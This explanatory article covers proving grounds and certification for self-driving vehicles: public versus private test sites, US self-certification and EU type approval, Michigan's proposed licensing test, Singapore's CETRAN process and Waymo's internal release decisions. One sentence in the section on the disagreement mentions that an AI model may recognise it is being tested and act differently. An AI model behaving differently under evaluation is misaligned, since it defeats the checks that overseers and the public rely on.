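# Public proving grounds and developer self-testing for autonomous systems

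## What proving grounds are, who owns them and how testing leads to permission to operate

A proving ground is a site, closed to the public, with roads or other surroundings built for testing machines. Armies use them to test weapons, and carmakers use them to test prototypes. Since about 2015, proving grounds for self-driving vehicles have spread in the United States, with mock city streets, working traffic signals and dummy pedestrians. Governments and public universities paid for some of these sites, while technology companies bought or leased their own. People disagree about who should do the testing and whether a new system should have to pass any test before it reaches the public. They now disagree about the same questions for drones and AI models.

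An autonomous vehicle (AV) has an automated driving system that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road. Many cars now steer and brake by themselves on a motorway, but they are not AVs because their drivers remain responsible and have to keep watching. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving.

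The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which its maker intends it to work. A robotaxi's domain might be mapped city streets, below 45 miles per hour, without snow. The domain determines which tests are worth running. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Webster, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 American test sites by US Army researchers, describes a former radar base in northern Minnesota with 23 winter courses and cold chambers that reach −40°F. An operator would learn little of use from a week of testing there if its robotaxis never left Phoenix, but a good deal if it planned to open in Minneapolis.

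### Simulation, closed course and public road

Developers test AVs in three places. In simulation, software feeds the driving system artificial traffic, so engineers can run a dangerous merge thousands of times without hurting anyone. But the results are only as good as the underlying model, including how it represents wet tarmac or a cyclist's behaviour.

A closed-course test is a physical test on a proving ground, where the tester controls the other vehicles, people and objects. Most of the work is scenario testing, which stages one defined situation at a time, such as another car cutting in, with chosen speeds and distances. The American Center for Mobility in Michigan lists equipment including a soft car-shaped target on a guided platform and a heated pedestrian dummy in its *Proving Ground & Map*. The site also has a 700-foot tunnel that cuts off satellite positioning, so that testers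 can watch a vehicle fall back on its own sensors. In a simpler arrangement at Castle, a former air force base in California that the robotaxi company Waymo leases, employees acted as the traffic by driving, cycling, walking and holding up stop signs, according to Webster and colleagues.

On a public road, engineers don't control what the vehicle encounters. It can face situations they never thought to test, and its mistakes can injure people who never agreed to take part. Some sites fall between a closed proving ground and a public road. Curiosity Lab in Peachtree Corners, Georgia, for example, runs its 1.5-mile test track through a technology park where people live and work.

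Engineers have not agreed on how much of each kind of testing is enough. *Unsettled Issues in Balancing Virtual, Closed-Course, and Public-Road Testing* (Beiker, 2019), a report for the engineering standards body SAE, lists among the open issues how to balance simulation with real-world testing and, more basically, what testing a system needs before it goes on the road.

### What "public" can mean

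People call a test site public because a public body owns it or paid for it, because outsiders may use it, or because its results bind somebody. Sites often meet some of these criteria but not others, so the word misleads unless a writer specifies which one is meant. The term "public facility" is best reserved for a site that a government, public agency or public university owns or mainly funds.

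Mcity, a 32-acre mock town at the University of Michigan, is the clearest example of a public proving ground. The university, a public institution, built it with the state transport department for about $10 million, according to METRO Magazine. The American Center for Mobility (ACM) is a nonprofit with state backing that occupies 500 acres of an old bomber plant near Ypsilanti, Michigan. Its founders were regional development bodies, state and local government leaders, university researchers and companies, according to ACM's *About ACM*.

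The ownership of GoMentum Station in Concord, California, is harder to classify. A county transport authority founded it, and the regional branch of the AAA motoring club later took it over. Craig (2019), in *AAA acquires largest autonomous vehicle test site in the USA*, described the deal as a purchase, while Contra Costa Transportation Authority's *Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg Visits Groundbreaking Vehicle Testing Facility* (2022) describes the club as the site's manager. Neither organization owned the land, which is part of a former naval weapons station. The US Navy still held it in May 2026, when the city council approved a deal to build housing there, according to KTVU's *Concord inches closer to building master-planned community on old Navy base*.

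Some proving grounds are privately owned, such as the 5,500-acre Arizona track that Waymo bought for $220 million in June 2026 (Electrek, *Waymo buys Apple’s abandoned self-driving car proving ground for $220M*, 2026).

Ownership does not determine who can use a proving ground. Any company can use Mcity if it signs the track agreement and shows proof of liability insurance. Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track* lists the price of a full day as $4,506 for members and $8,652 for most other companies. State and federal agencies are also customers and pay the member price. Ford owns its proving ground in Arizona, but outside firms can rent its surfaces or have Ford's staff test their vehicles. Castle is closed to almost everyone.

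A proving ground can also be open to paying customers without making test results public. ACM advertises a confidential test environment, which is sensible because its customers compete with each other. Presumably, then, Michigan taxpayers who helped pay for the tunnel will not learn how any particular vehicle behaved inside it.

None of these four sites has the power to keep a vehicle off the road. The Contra Costa Transportation Authority described the public side's benefits from GoMentum as early access to new technology and better-informed policy, neither of which lets it block a vehicle. A test determines permission to operate only when a law or a regulator requires a system to pass it before operating in public. This has little to do with who owns the track. European approval rules, for example, allow an officially designated testing body to supervise tests at the manufacturer's own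 facilities, and the results can count towards a legally required approval. A state can also build a track and attach no consequences to the test results.

### Building, studying and judging

A test site can be used to develop a system, do research or evaluate a finished product. These uses require different conditions, but people confuse them, partly because the same intersection and dummy pedestrian may serve for all three.

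During development, an engineer who is fixing a fault wants to stage the same failure repeatedly, change the software between runs, and keep the results inside the company. Waymo (2020) described Castle this way, as one stage in a cycle in which the company gathers data on the road, searches it for interesting encounters, updates the software and tests the update. A failed run is useful here because the tests are meant to find failures.

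Researchers need results that other people can check and prices that a grant can cover. Mcity has worked to provide both. Mcity reported that the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, paid for two years of upgrades that let researchers around the country use the Mcity track remotely. A separate fund covers 90% of the cost for researchers who have no sponsor, according to Mcity's *For Academic Researchers*.

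Judging a product requires a fixed version of it, a pass mark set beforehand, and an examiner who does not lose money if it fails. Secrecy helps the developer build the product, but it becomes a problem in judging because people outside the company want to rely on the verdict. Rehearsal becomes a problem too. Practising a manoeuvre two hundred times on a track is good engineering, but it makes that manoeuvre on that track a poor test.

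Much of the dispute over public test grounds comes from confusing these jobs. Waymo has plenty of track of its own, which shows that it can build without public help but leaves open who should judge what it builds. Testing at Michigan's public test center also doesn't prove that a vehicle has had an independent check, since the vehicle may have been there for development, on the client's terms.

The sites' own vocabulary adds to the confusion, because it can suggest that they certify vehicles themselves. Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *American Center for Mobility a catalyst for global automotive leadership* (2016), which announced the project, gave ACM's focus as "testing, verification and certification". Webster and colleagues use the more exact term "self-certifying", meaning that companies go there to gather evidence for certificates they will sign themselves. ACM also offers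 the test programs of federal safety standards and of crash-rating organisations. A company can book one of these before a launch as a practice test, and if the car fails, its engineers can work on it further.

### Self-certification and type approval

The meaning of "certification" depends on the country. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator acts afterwards. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone sells or uses the vehicle.

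The United States uses self-certification, in which the company that builds a vehicle certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without advance government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces these standards, which set minimum performance levels for things such as headlights and automatic emergency brakes. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* presents self-certification as a strength because manufacturers avoid the cost and delay of lengthy government-mandated testing and can bring safety improvements to market sooner.

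A manufacturer has wide freedom in choosing its evidence that a vehicle meets the federal standards. The standards contain detailed test procedures, but these govern NHTSA's own testing. NHTSA (2020) restated that a manufacturer need not design its vehicle so that the official tests can be run on it. This matters for AVs built without a brake pedal, because a test driver cannot carry out a procedure that requires pressing one.

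Enforcement comes later, through a compliance testing program that NHTSA has run since 1968 and for which it can pick new vehicles at random. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls this "trust-but verify". It argues that companies build in a margin above the legal minimum because they cannot know which car the agency will pick. The council has an obvious interest in defending the system its members already work under. Its reasoning is still fair, though European authorities also check production vehicles.

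A margin above the minimum helps less for automated driving, because it is useful only where a minimum exists. A vehicle can meet every standard for lamps and brakes without anyone outside the company having examined how its software responds when a lorry cuts in. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits both for testing AVs and for deploying them.

In the European Union, type approval covers all new vehicles and their systems and components (European Commission, 2025). The manufacturer submits a design with evidence that it meets the technical requirements. If the approval authority is satisfied, the manufacturer may sell any number of vehicles of that type. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, participating countries also recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the process in each one.

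In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules as two texts. The first, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries to write into their own law, whether they use self-certification or type approval. The second, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and accept each other's approvals.

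According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life and show that its virtual test tools are credible. It must also show, through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, adds a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After launch, the manufacturer must carry out in-service monitoring by collecting and reporting data on how its vehicles perform in public use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the working group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

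The manufacturer produces the evidence in both regimes, but they differ in whether an authority has to accept it before the first vehicle carries a passenger. The type-approval regime is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the draft of Regulation 185 arrived on 28 July and that governments then had six months to object, until about the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

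### Where the disagreement lies

People hold three positions on these arrangements. Some want every system to pass independent tests at a public test ground before it operates among the public, with the developer neither designing nor marking the tests. Others defend developer self-testing, in which the company designs, runs and judges its own tests. They argue that the people who built a system know best where it is likely to fail, and that a long record on real roads is better evidence than a day on a test course. A third group would combine a safety case from the developer, track tests to check parts of it, outside audits, and monitoring once the system is in service.

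Some of their disagreements are factual. Researchers can calculate how many miles a fleet must drive before its crash record proves anything, and test whether a staged course catches faults that the developer missed. They can also examine the record of the existing public sites, including who has used them and who has gained. Another question is whether a system behaves the same way in a test as it does outside. For a car, this depends mostly on whether the course resembles the road. AI models, which government bodies in the United States and Britain now test before release, pose a different problem because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and act differently.

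## The case for a public test ground as an independent gate

In October 2024 Henry Liu, the engineering professor who runs Mcity, called for a national driver's test for self-driving vehicles. Krisher (2024) reported the proposal for the Associated Press in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*. The test would cover skills human learners need, such as turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. It would be a gate, meaning a test that a system must pass before the law or a regulator lets it operate in public.

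The United States has no federal gate of this kind. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road. Singapore has such a gate, at a test centre that public bodies set up and run.

### Why outsiders should do the testing

A company that tests its own vehicle has a stake in passing, and it picks the scenarios, decides what counts as a failure and chooses what to publish. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what Waymo, Cruise and Aurora had disclosed about their testing and found the details of the protocols largely inaccessible to the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell a demanding test program from a lenient one. The paper proposes that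 a third party treat the vehicle as a black box and judge only what it does in traffic, so that the verdict doesn't depend on the company's account of its software.

This is a good reason not to rely on a company's verdict alone, though it isn't evidence that the verdict is wrong. A company that has tested well is also worse off when nobody can check its verdict.

The second premise concerns people who never agreed to take part, such as a cyclist in the lane next to a robotaxi. Liu says a test should prevent "a public hazard", and Krisher reports that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi dragged one in San Francisco in 2023. On a closed course, testers can use a dummy wherever a pedestrian would be in danger. A fairly basic test might catch many problems, because most AV crashes happen in ordinary circumstances. Liu and colleagues cite a study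 in which over 90% of them happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

But a gate can't supply the missing consent. Liu accepts that no test would prevent every crash. In *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles*, John Maddox (2017), then head of ACM in Michigan, similarly told a US Senate committee that no amount of testing and simulation could guarantee that a vehicle had met every possible scenario before deployment. Driver education can't guarantee that for a person either, he said. A gate can only keep the worst vehicles away from bystanders, who will still be exposed to others that are learning.

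### One test for every company

Supporters also want results that people can compare across companies, because nobody can rank the vehicles if each company reports its own tests. An earlier University of Michigan paper, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle's *Driver’s licenses for self-driving cars?*, argued for licensing tests on the ground that manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their vehicles will perform differently on the road.

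*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part test that developers could share. The first part, called the Driver Licensing Test in the paper and since renamed the Behavioral Competency Test, has 14 scenarios, including a car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and a merge into a roundabout.

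The researchers built the cut-in scenario from 11,701 real cut-ins in a driving dataset. The gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each test case. The researchers used these to calculate how hard the AV must brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins. They discarded cases that need almost no response and cases where no driver could avoid a collision, then sampled the rest at low, medium and high risk, with more cases at the higher risk levels. The AV faces each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed scenario fails the whole test. An open-source driving system tested in simulation passed 6 of the 14 scenarios.

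The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often the AV would crash per mile. It puts the AV in simulated traffic where other drivers make dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do, then weights each crash to correct for this. If a certain dangerous move is a thousand times as common in the simulation as on the road, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives a crash rate that can be compared with a human driver's.

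Even so, two passes may not mean the same thing. When the group tried the first part on a Tesla at Mcity, the testers could not set the car's speed because they were treating it as a black box. They measured its speed, 20 miles per hour, and generated the test cases from that. A slower car would have faced different cases. Scenarios may also differ because companies plan to operate in different places. Huei Peng, a former director of Mcity, said of an earlier library of 50 scenarios that testers should choose from it according to where and how an AV will operate. That is sensible, but a shuttle and a robotaxi could then both pass "the Mcity test" after facing different scenarios. The crash rate is the better basis for comparison, provided the companies' vehicles run in the same simulated traffic.

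### Small companies and public results

Waymo paid $220 million for its proving ground in Arizona, which is more than most companies can afford. The same sum would rent Mcity, in Michigan, every day for about 70 years at the daily rate for non-members. Public money can spread the cost of a proving ground over many users. Maddox put the direct investment in ACM at $110 million.

On its own, this argument supports shared tracks, which a commercial owner can also rent out. It becomes part of the case for a public gate once the law requires a closed-course test, because the rule would favour companies rich enough to own a proving ground unless others had an affordable place to take the test.

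The remaining premise is that public tests can yield public results. Liu told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that a dedicated federal research program would support "transparent, comparable, and auditable" evaluation, according to Mcity (2026). Mcity's practice shows how hard it is to make results public when companies come voluntarily. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*, Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, wrote that they had given a range of commercial systems the licensing test and found several deficiencies that required software changes. They did not name the systems or the deficiencies, and they assured companies that they would keep control of their proprietary data.

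Voluntary test grounds are understandably discreet about failures, since a company that expects its failures to be published can stay away. If testing is compulsory, the examiner can publish failures because developers have to bring their vehicles anyway. This is the best reason for making testing at a public track a legal requirement.

### How far the American advocates go

Liu and Maddox supply most of the premises, but neither proposes a public body that owns the track, runs the test and can keep a vehicle off the road. Liu told the Associated Press that the test could be a regulation "or perhaps" voluntary. In The Hill, Liu and McGuire wrote that the tests need not take place in Ann Arbor, that "industry or third parties" could run them at any suitable site, and that manufacturers would pass and then self-certify. Under that proposal, a company could run Michigan's test on its own vehicles.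 The federal research program that Liu described to Congress in 2026 "would not regulate technology."

Maddox wanted public proving grounds, but not as a general gate. In his testimony, he asked Congress to fund a federal program of proving grounds and to speed up voluntary standards. He saw track testing as one of three tools, alongside simulation and road testing. He said a track gives developers a safe and repeatable place to build enough confidence to go on the road, but "can never accommodate all scenarios". Maddox opposed detailed performance standards for the time being because engineers had not agreed on what to put in them. He warned that standards written too early could create a "false sense of safety", in which people trust a vehicle because its maker advertises that it meets the standards.

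Maddox made one exception, for AVs that can't legally be sold without an exemption from existing standards, for instance because they lack human controls. He said their makers should have to show that the vehicle was at least as safe as a conventional one, ideally with track, road and simulation data. He also said the federal regulator should make the final judgment.

His objection about timing is weaker than it was in 2017. Governments have since agreed on UN rules for automated driving, although these rely more on safety management than on fixed tests. The warning about false reassurance still applies to any gate that issues a pass certificate.

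### Singapore's staged gate

In Singapore, every AV must undergo safety assessments at a test centre called CETRAN before it can drive on public roads, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* by the Land Transport Authority (LTA), the regulator. The LTA launched the centre with Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and JTC, a government agency that develops industrial land (Smart Nation, *CETRAN*). NTU operates the 1.8-hectare circuit and evaluates the vehicles. The circuit has working traffic lights at a crossroads and a T-junction (Smart Nation, 2017), as well as a rain simulator and a flood zone (MDDI, *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore’s First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre*).

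A company begins by proposing the exact area where it wants to run. It must insure the vehicle against injury and damage to others and fit a data recorder. LTA then assigns it to one of two tracks. The faster one is for vehicles that already have a strong record elsewhere, with several of them in similar use for at least a year. These vehicles go through five steps:

1. The Milestone 1 test, on the closed circuit, checks basic manoeuvres.
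2. The company demonstrates the vehicle at the place where it will operate.
3. Assessors review documents on how the company will manage the operation.
4. They assess its remote operations, including the equipment and procedures that staff use to control vehicles from a distance.
5. The vehicle drives its approved route for a set period with an operator on board, while assessors study the data.

Only then may it run without anyone on board to intervene.

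The slower track is for vehicles still in development. They too must pass Milestone 1, and they keep an operator on board throughout. To drive in heavy traffic or through difficult junctions, they must also pass Milestone 2, which combines a document review, simulation, advanced manoeuvres on the circuit and a road test. A company that wants to remove the operator must pass Milestone 2, maintain a good record for a fixed period, present a realistic plan and then join the faster track.

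Milestone 1 looks much like a driving test. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) gives an eyewitness account of a shuttle from the ride-hailing company Grab and its Chinese partner WeRide taking it in September 2025. The shuttle encountered a person on a zebra crossing, a dummy that stepped out where it shouldn't, and another dummy standing in the middle of the road. The test also examines emergency stops. Grab and WeRide spent a month and a half preparing their shuttles before the shuttles passed.

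Milestone 2 requires more judgment. In his slides, *Main Challenges in Deploying Autonomous Fleets*, Niels de Boer, CETRAN's program director, compares the braking tests for the two milestones. Both diagrams mark a stopping distance of two metres, but a vehicle that approaches the obstacle at speed and stops in time hasn't driven well. De Boer says that in the harder test the vehicle should ease off early, as a driver does by lifting a foot from the accelerator, which leaves more time to respond and makes the final braking gentler.

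Whether a vehicle passes is partly a matter of discretion. CETRAN writes a report with a recommendation, which LTA treats as one of several criteria for its decision. For the final stage on the road, Jeffrey Siow, the acting transport minister, said that vehicles must cover "sufficient distance" on the actual route without the safety operator intervening and handle various traffic scenarios. Singapore's technical guidelines for AVs date from 2021 and are under review.

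CETRAN told Autonomous Vehicle International that an LTA licence specifies the trial area, hours and weather, and whether a safety driver must be present. A vehicle that passes is therefore cleared for one operational design domain, not for Singapore's roads in general.

By January 2022, CETRAN had tested and approved more than 40 vehicles for the roads, including taxis, buses and sweepers, according to The Star's *Over 50 driverless vehicles approved for trials on S’pore’s roads* (2022). Without the number of attempts, this count does not show how hard the test is. More recently, the transport group ComfortDelGro passed Milestone 1 with its first batch of shuttles and then received approval for road trials, as TechNode Global reported.

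Singapore is the best working example of a public gate, but the closed course is only a small part of its assessment. The course screens out vehicles that can't stop for a test dummy. The later steps depend on documents, a record from other countries and weeks of supervised driving among the public.

### China's permits

Liu told the Associated Press that China, like Europe, already puts AVs through basic third-party tests. Chinese companies also need permits for road testing, even for cars that still rely on a human. In October 2026 Volkswagen announced that it had a permit to test Level 3 driving on public roads in the city of Hefei. At Level 3 a car drives itself in set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. Volkswagen described the framework behind the permit as China's strictest for Level 3 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in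 China, eyes 2027*). The company did not say which authority had issued the permit, how many cars it covered or which roads they could use.

An announcement like that shows that official permission came before the road tests. Outsiders can't tell from it what the cars had to do on a closed course to get that permission, so it is weak evidence that compulsory tests produce public results.

### When the examiner wants the vehicles to succeed

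Critics of public gates can point out that public bodies have interests too. An agency with a service to open has a reason to pass a vehicle that is nearly good enough. In Singapore, LTA decides whether an AV may use the road, but it also promotes AVs on its website as an answer to the country's shortage of workers. It opened a driverless-technology shuttle service in the Punggol district to the public in April 2026, according to Southeast Asia Infra. When CETRAN launched, a transport minister called it a step towards "realising our vision" of self-driving vehicles for short local trips, according to MDDI's *Launch of CETRAN and Test Circuit at CleanTech Park*.

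American sites have similar ties. ACM's founders include Michigan's economic development corporation. At the hearing where Liu testified, Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan praised Mcity as the kind of research infrastructure "that keeps America competitive".

Fees also make a test ground dependent on the developers it examines. A track funded by bookings needs repeat customers, and may lose them to a more lenient track if it is strict. Liu and McGuire's plan to let many sites run the same test would allow developers to choose the most lenient one. A single compulsory site would prevent this, but the strictness of testing would then depend entirely on the ministry responsible for that site.

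Supporters answer that the roles are separate. CETRAN tests vehicles and makes recommendations, while the Land Transport Authority (LTA) decides. NTU's *Centre of Excellence for Testing & Research of Autonomous Vehicles* states that the centre doesn't directly develop new AV technology. An official who wanted to approve a bad vehicle would have to overrule a written report. This is a safeguard, but a weak one if no outsider sees the report. The report could be kept secret, since an LTA form for trials on public paths restricts what applicants may do with assessment documents that LTA marks confidential.

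Supporters can also argue that a government promoting AVs has reason to be cautious. Liu and McGuire cite a survey in which only 13% of drivers would trust a ride in a self-driving vehicle, and they think distrust is holding deployment back. If so, a government that wants AVs to last would be foolish to approve a dangerous one. This is plausible, but a developer such as Waymo can make the same argument about itself, since fear of a crash should also give it a fairly strong reason to be careful.

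Unlike a company, a public examiner has a duty to answer for its decisions. Siow had to explain LTA's criteria in an official reply. The Asia News Network commentary *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles* urged the government to go further and explain its considerations clearly to the public. The objection about promoters therefore doesn't defeat the case for a public gate, but it does make public ownership the least important part of that case. Publishing the reports, including those on vehicles that failed, would do more for independence than owning the test ground.

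### Whether the gate becomes a checklist

A fixed test also encourages companies to prepare for that test and little else. Supporters reply that the examiner can vary it. In the Michigan group's simulated traffic, other vehicles start in different places and behave differently on every lap, which Liu and colleagues say reduces the risk of gaming. According to GovInsider's *A hands-on approach to hands-off vehicles*, CETRAN learns what is most important to regulate as it conducts its safety checks, so it could update its test over time.

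If CETRAN changes its requirements from one year to the next, or tailors them to each route, a company can't be sure what it must do to pass, and the public can't compare this year's shuttle with last year's. An examiner could keep a core set of scenarios fixed and vary the rest, but then only the results from the fixed scenarios would be comparable.

De Boer raises a problem that more scenarios won't solve. He argues in his slides that traffic is too complex to describe fully, that engineers can't verify machine learning with traditional automotive methods, and that an outside tester can't properly assess cybersecurity without detailed knowledge of the system's internals. He concludes that as systems grow more complex, a third party has to check the developer's data and processes as well as the vehicle. This contradicts the Michigan group, which considers testing without inside knowledge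 a strength because it treats every company alike. Singapore's document reviews follow de Boer's view. They can reveal faults that tests with dummy pedestrians would miss, but they also make the examiner rely again on evidence that the developer wrote.

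## The case for testing by the developer

If an outside examiner ends up reading the developer's own documents, the developer can fairly ask what the examiner adds. Companies that defend self-testing argue that they know their system's weaknesses and can retest it whenever they change the software. They also drive on real roads, where they continually encounter situations that nobody had thought to stage.

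Before Liu called for a driving test in 2024, Waymo's engineers had described a basic test as "too low a bar" for deciding whether an AV is safe (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). The road part of a human's licence test covers ordinary driving, whereas an AV must also cope when a crash is imminent or a component fails. This is a good reason not to rely on a driving test alone, but not to drop it, because a vehicle that fails even a basic test shouldn't be carrying passengers.

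### Knowing where to look

The developer's knowledge is especially useful when an AV moves somewhere new. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo extended its tests from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Waymo's cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and scooter and skateboard riders passing close and fast were 17 times as common. The existing tests covered riders who travelled along the road like a vehicle or used a crosswalk like a pedestrian, but included few who started in a crosswalk and suddenly veered out of it. Waymo's testers therefore staged this case, with a pickup truck parked near the corner to hide the scooter from the car. They also staged a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

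To find the gap in its scooter testing, Waymo needed a record of what it had already tested and sensor data from San Francisco's streets. An outside examiner could guess that San Francisco has more pedestrians than Chandler, but would have neither the record nor the data unless the company provided them.

Outsiders would also struggle to keep up with software changes. Waymo repeats its readiness analysis for safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Its collision tests must finish within several weeks of engineers choosing a candidate version, and engineers can run them on individual changes before then. Grab and WeRide, by comparison, spent a month and a half preparing for the first of Singapore's tests. Requiring a new track test for every version would delay all updates, including safety fixes, but without retests the certificate would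 soon cover software the car no longer used. A regulator could require retests only after major changes, but it would probably depend on the developer to say which changes were major.

### From a surprise on the road to a simulated test

Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, and later co-founded the developer Aurora. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), he told a Senate committee how road driving improves a system. He explained this again to a panel that NHTSA held in 2020, which Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* summarises.

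Test vehicles with people aboard record what happens around them on public roads. When the recordings contain a crash or an awkward encounter, engineers replay it in a simulator and vary the details. If a van pulled out of a driveway, for instance, the engineers might rerun the scene with the van moving faster or starting closer to the car. Urmson's team at Google tried hundreds of variations on each crash. Engineers use what they learn to update the software across the whole fleet. The cars then return to the road, where engineers can check that the change works and record other unexpected events.

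Developers do most of their test driving in simulation. Urmson told the senators that Google's software drove more than 3 million simulated miles a day, about twice what its cars had driven autonomously on roads in seven years. The Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) reports that some of the simulated scenes came from staff whose job was to imagine unusual situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road with a giant rubber ball. But engineers still need road tests to check the simulator. Chris Gerdes, who directs an automotive research centre at Stanford University, told the 2020 panel that without public-road testing researchers wouldn't know how wrong their models were.

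Waymo's figures give some idea of how often road testing reveals situations missing from a developer's scenario library. Before its cars went driverless in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had created the danger. Each simulation showed what would have happened if a test driver on a real road had not taken over from the software. Kusano and colleagues report that 106 of these events, or 25%, matched nothing in the company's scenario library. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

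The full evaluation contained more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Its designers had thought hard about what to stage, but they still missed a quarter of the situations that came up on the road. Michigan's licensing test, with 14 types of scenario, would presumably miss more. But engineers could learn from these collisions without anyone being hurt only because a trained driver was watching the road and took over.

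### Tracks, simulation and supervised driving at Waymo

*Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) reports that Waymo had staged more than 40,000 different scenarios on private tracks. Before staging a near miss, the crew rehearses with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. They mark the last point at which the AV can brake in time and a line that the other participants should not cross. Then they run the scene at a safe distance and record the sensor data. Engineers can later change the speeds or positions of the other road users in the recording to turn a safe encounter into an emergency. They build a scene entirely in simulation if it is too dangerous for the track or needs something the track lacks, such as a light-rail train.

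The scoring also takes place in simulation, where engineers compare the AV with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. No real driver meets that standard all the time. The AV must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries within each of the 35 groups, so good results with cars can't offset bad results with cyclists.

Waymo then repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track, running the same software and using soft dummies that the car can hit safely. It checks that the simulator produced at least as many collisions as the track did, because a simulator that produced fewer would make the car look safer than it is. In this process, Waymo uses the track mainly to supply material for the simulator and to check its results.

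Even so, Waymo evidently values closed courses highly. The $220 million site it bought in Arizona is on the edge of metropolitan Phoenix, according to ABC15, and Chrysler tested cars there before Apple did. Apple had paid $125 million for it in 2021, Electrek reported. When Waymo bought the site, it was trying to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year. The price is only a rough measure of the track's value to Waymo, since land near a large city has other uses. Still, Waymo wanted more track even though it had a large fleet and an advanced simulator. This suggests that road miles haven't made proving grounds obsolete, though it doesn't settle who should judge the finished car.

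Other developers are less enthusiastic about traditional track tests. Waabi, which is developing self-driving trucks, argues that these tests are slow to set up, hard to repeat exactly and limited in variety, and that some dangerous scenes can't be staged with real objects. It instead drives a real truck around a track while a simulator adds imaginary traffic to what the sensors detect. This method still requires a track, and Waabi is promoting its own technology.

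On public roads, Waymo starts in a new place with people driving. It then lets the software drive with a trained operator on board, and removes the operator only after a separate review. Driverless service begins in a small area with few trips. Engineers also run new software on old road recordings to estimate how often it would crash, and compare that estimate with human crash rates in similar conditions.

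### Deciding to release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the 12 criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a version is ready. Several concern driving, such as predicted crashes per million miles, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules, and how often the car stops where it shouldn't. Others include cybersecurity and whether staff have dealt with known bugs.

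Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. Besides approving or rejecting the version, the board can limit how many miles the fleet drives, allot more miles to one city than another, or release the software to a few cars first. After the launch, staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions and can suspend the service.

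Waymo also maintains a safety case for the methods themselves, arguing that they would catch an unsafe version. The people who write it do not run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

As described, this process covers far more than a track test could. But Favarò and colleagues don't say what Waymo's target for predicted crashes is, or how close a given version came to missing it. They write that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, after discussing more precisely what to measure.

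### Who marks the test

Kusano and colleagues give an example of the judgment involved. In one proposed release, the software had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. Engineers found that the new version braked earlier and harder, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Measured against the human model, the new version had only one more collision, and it still met the target. The engineers decided that the new version was more cautious and did no further testing.

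Their reasoning is sensible, but the score had got worse, and the company that built the car decided that this didn't matter. Critics of self-testing want someone else to make that decision, or at least to see it.

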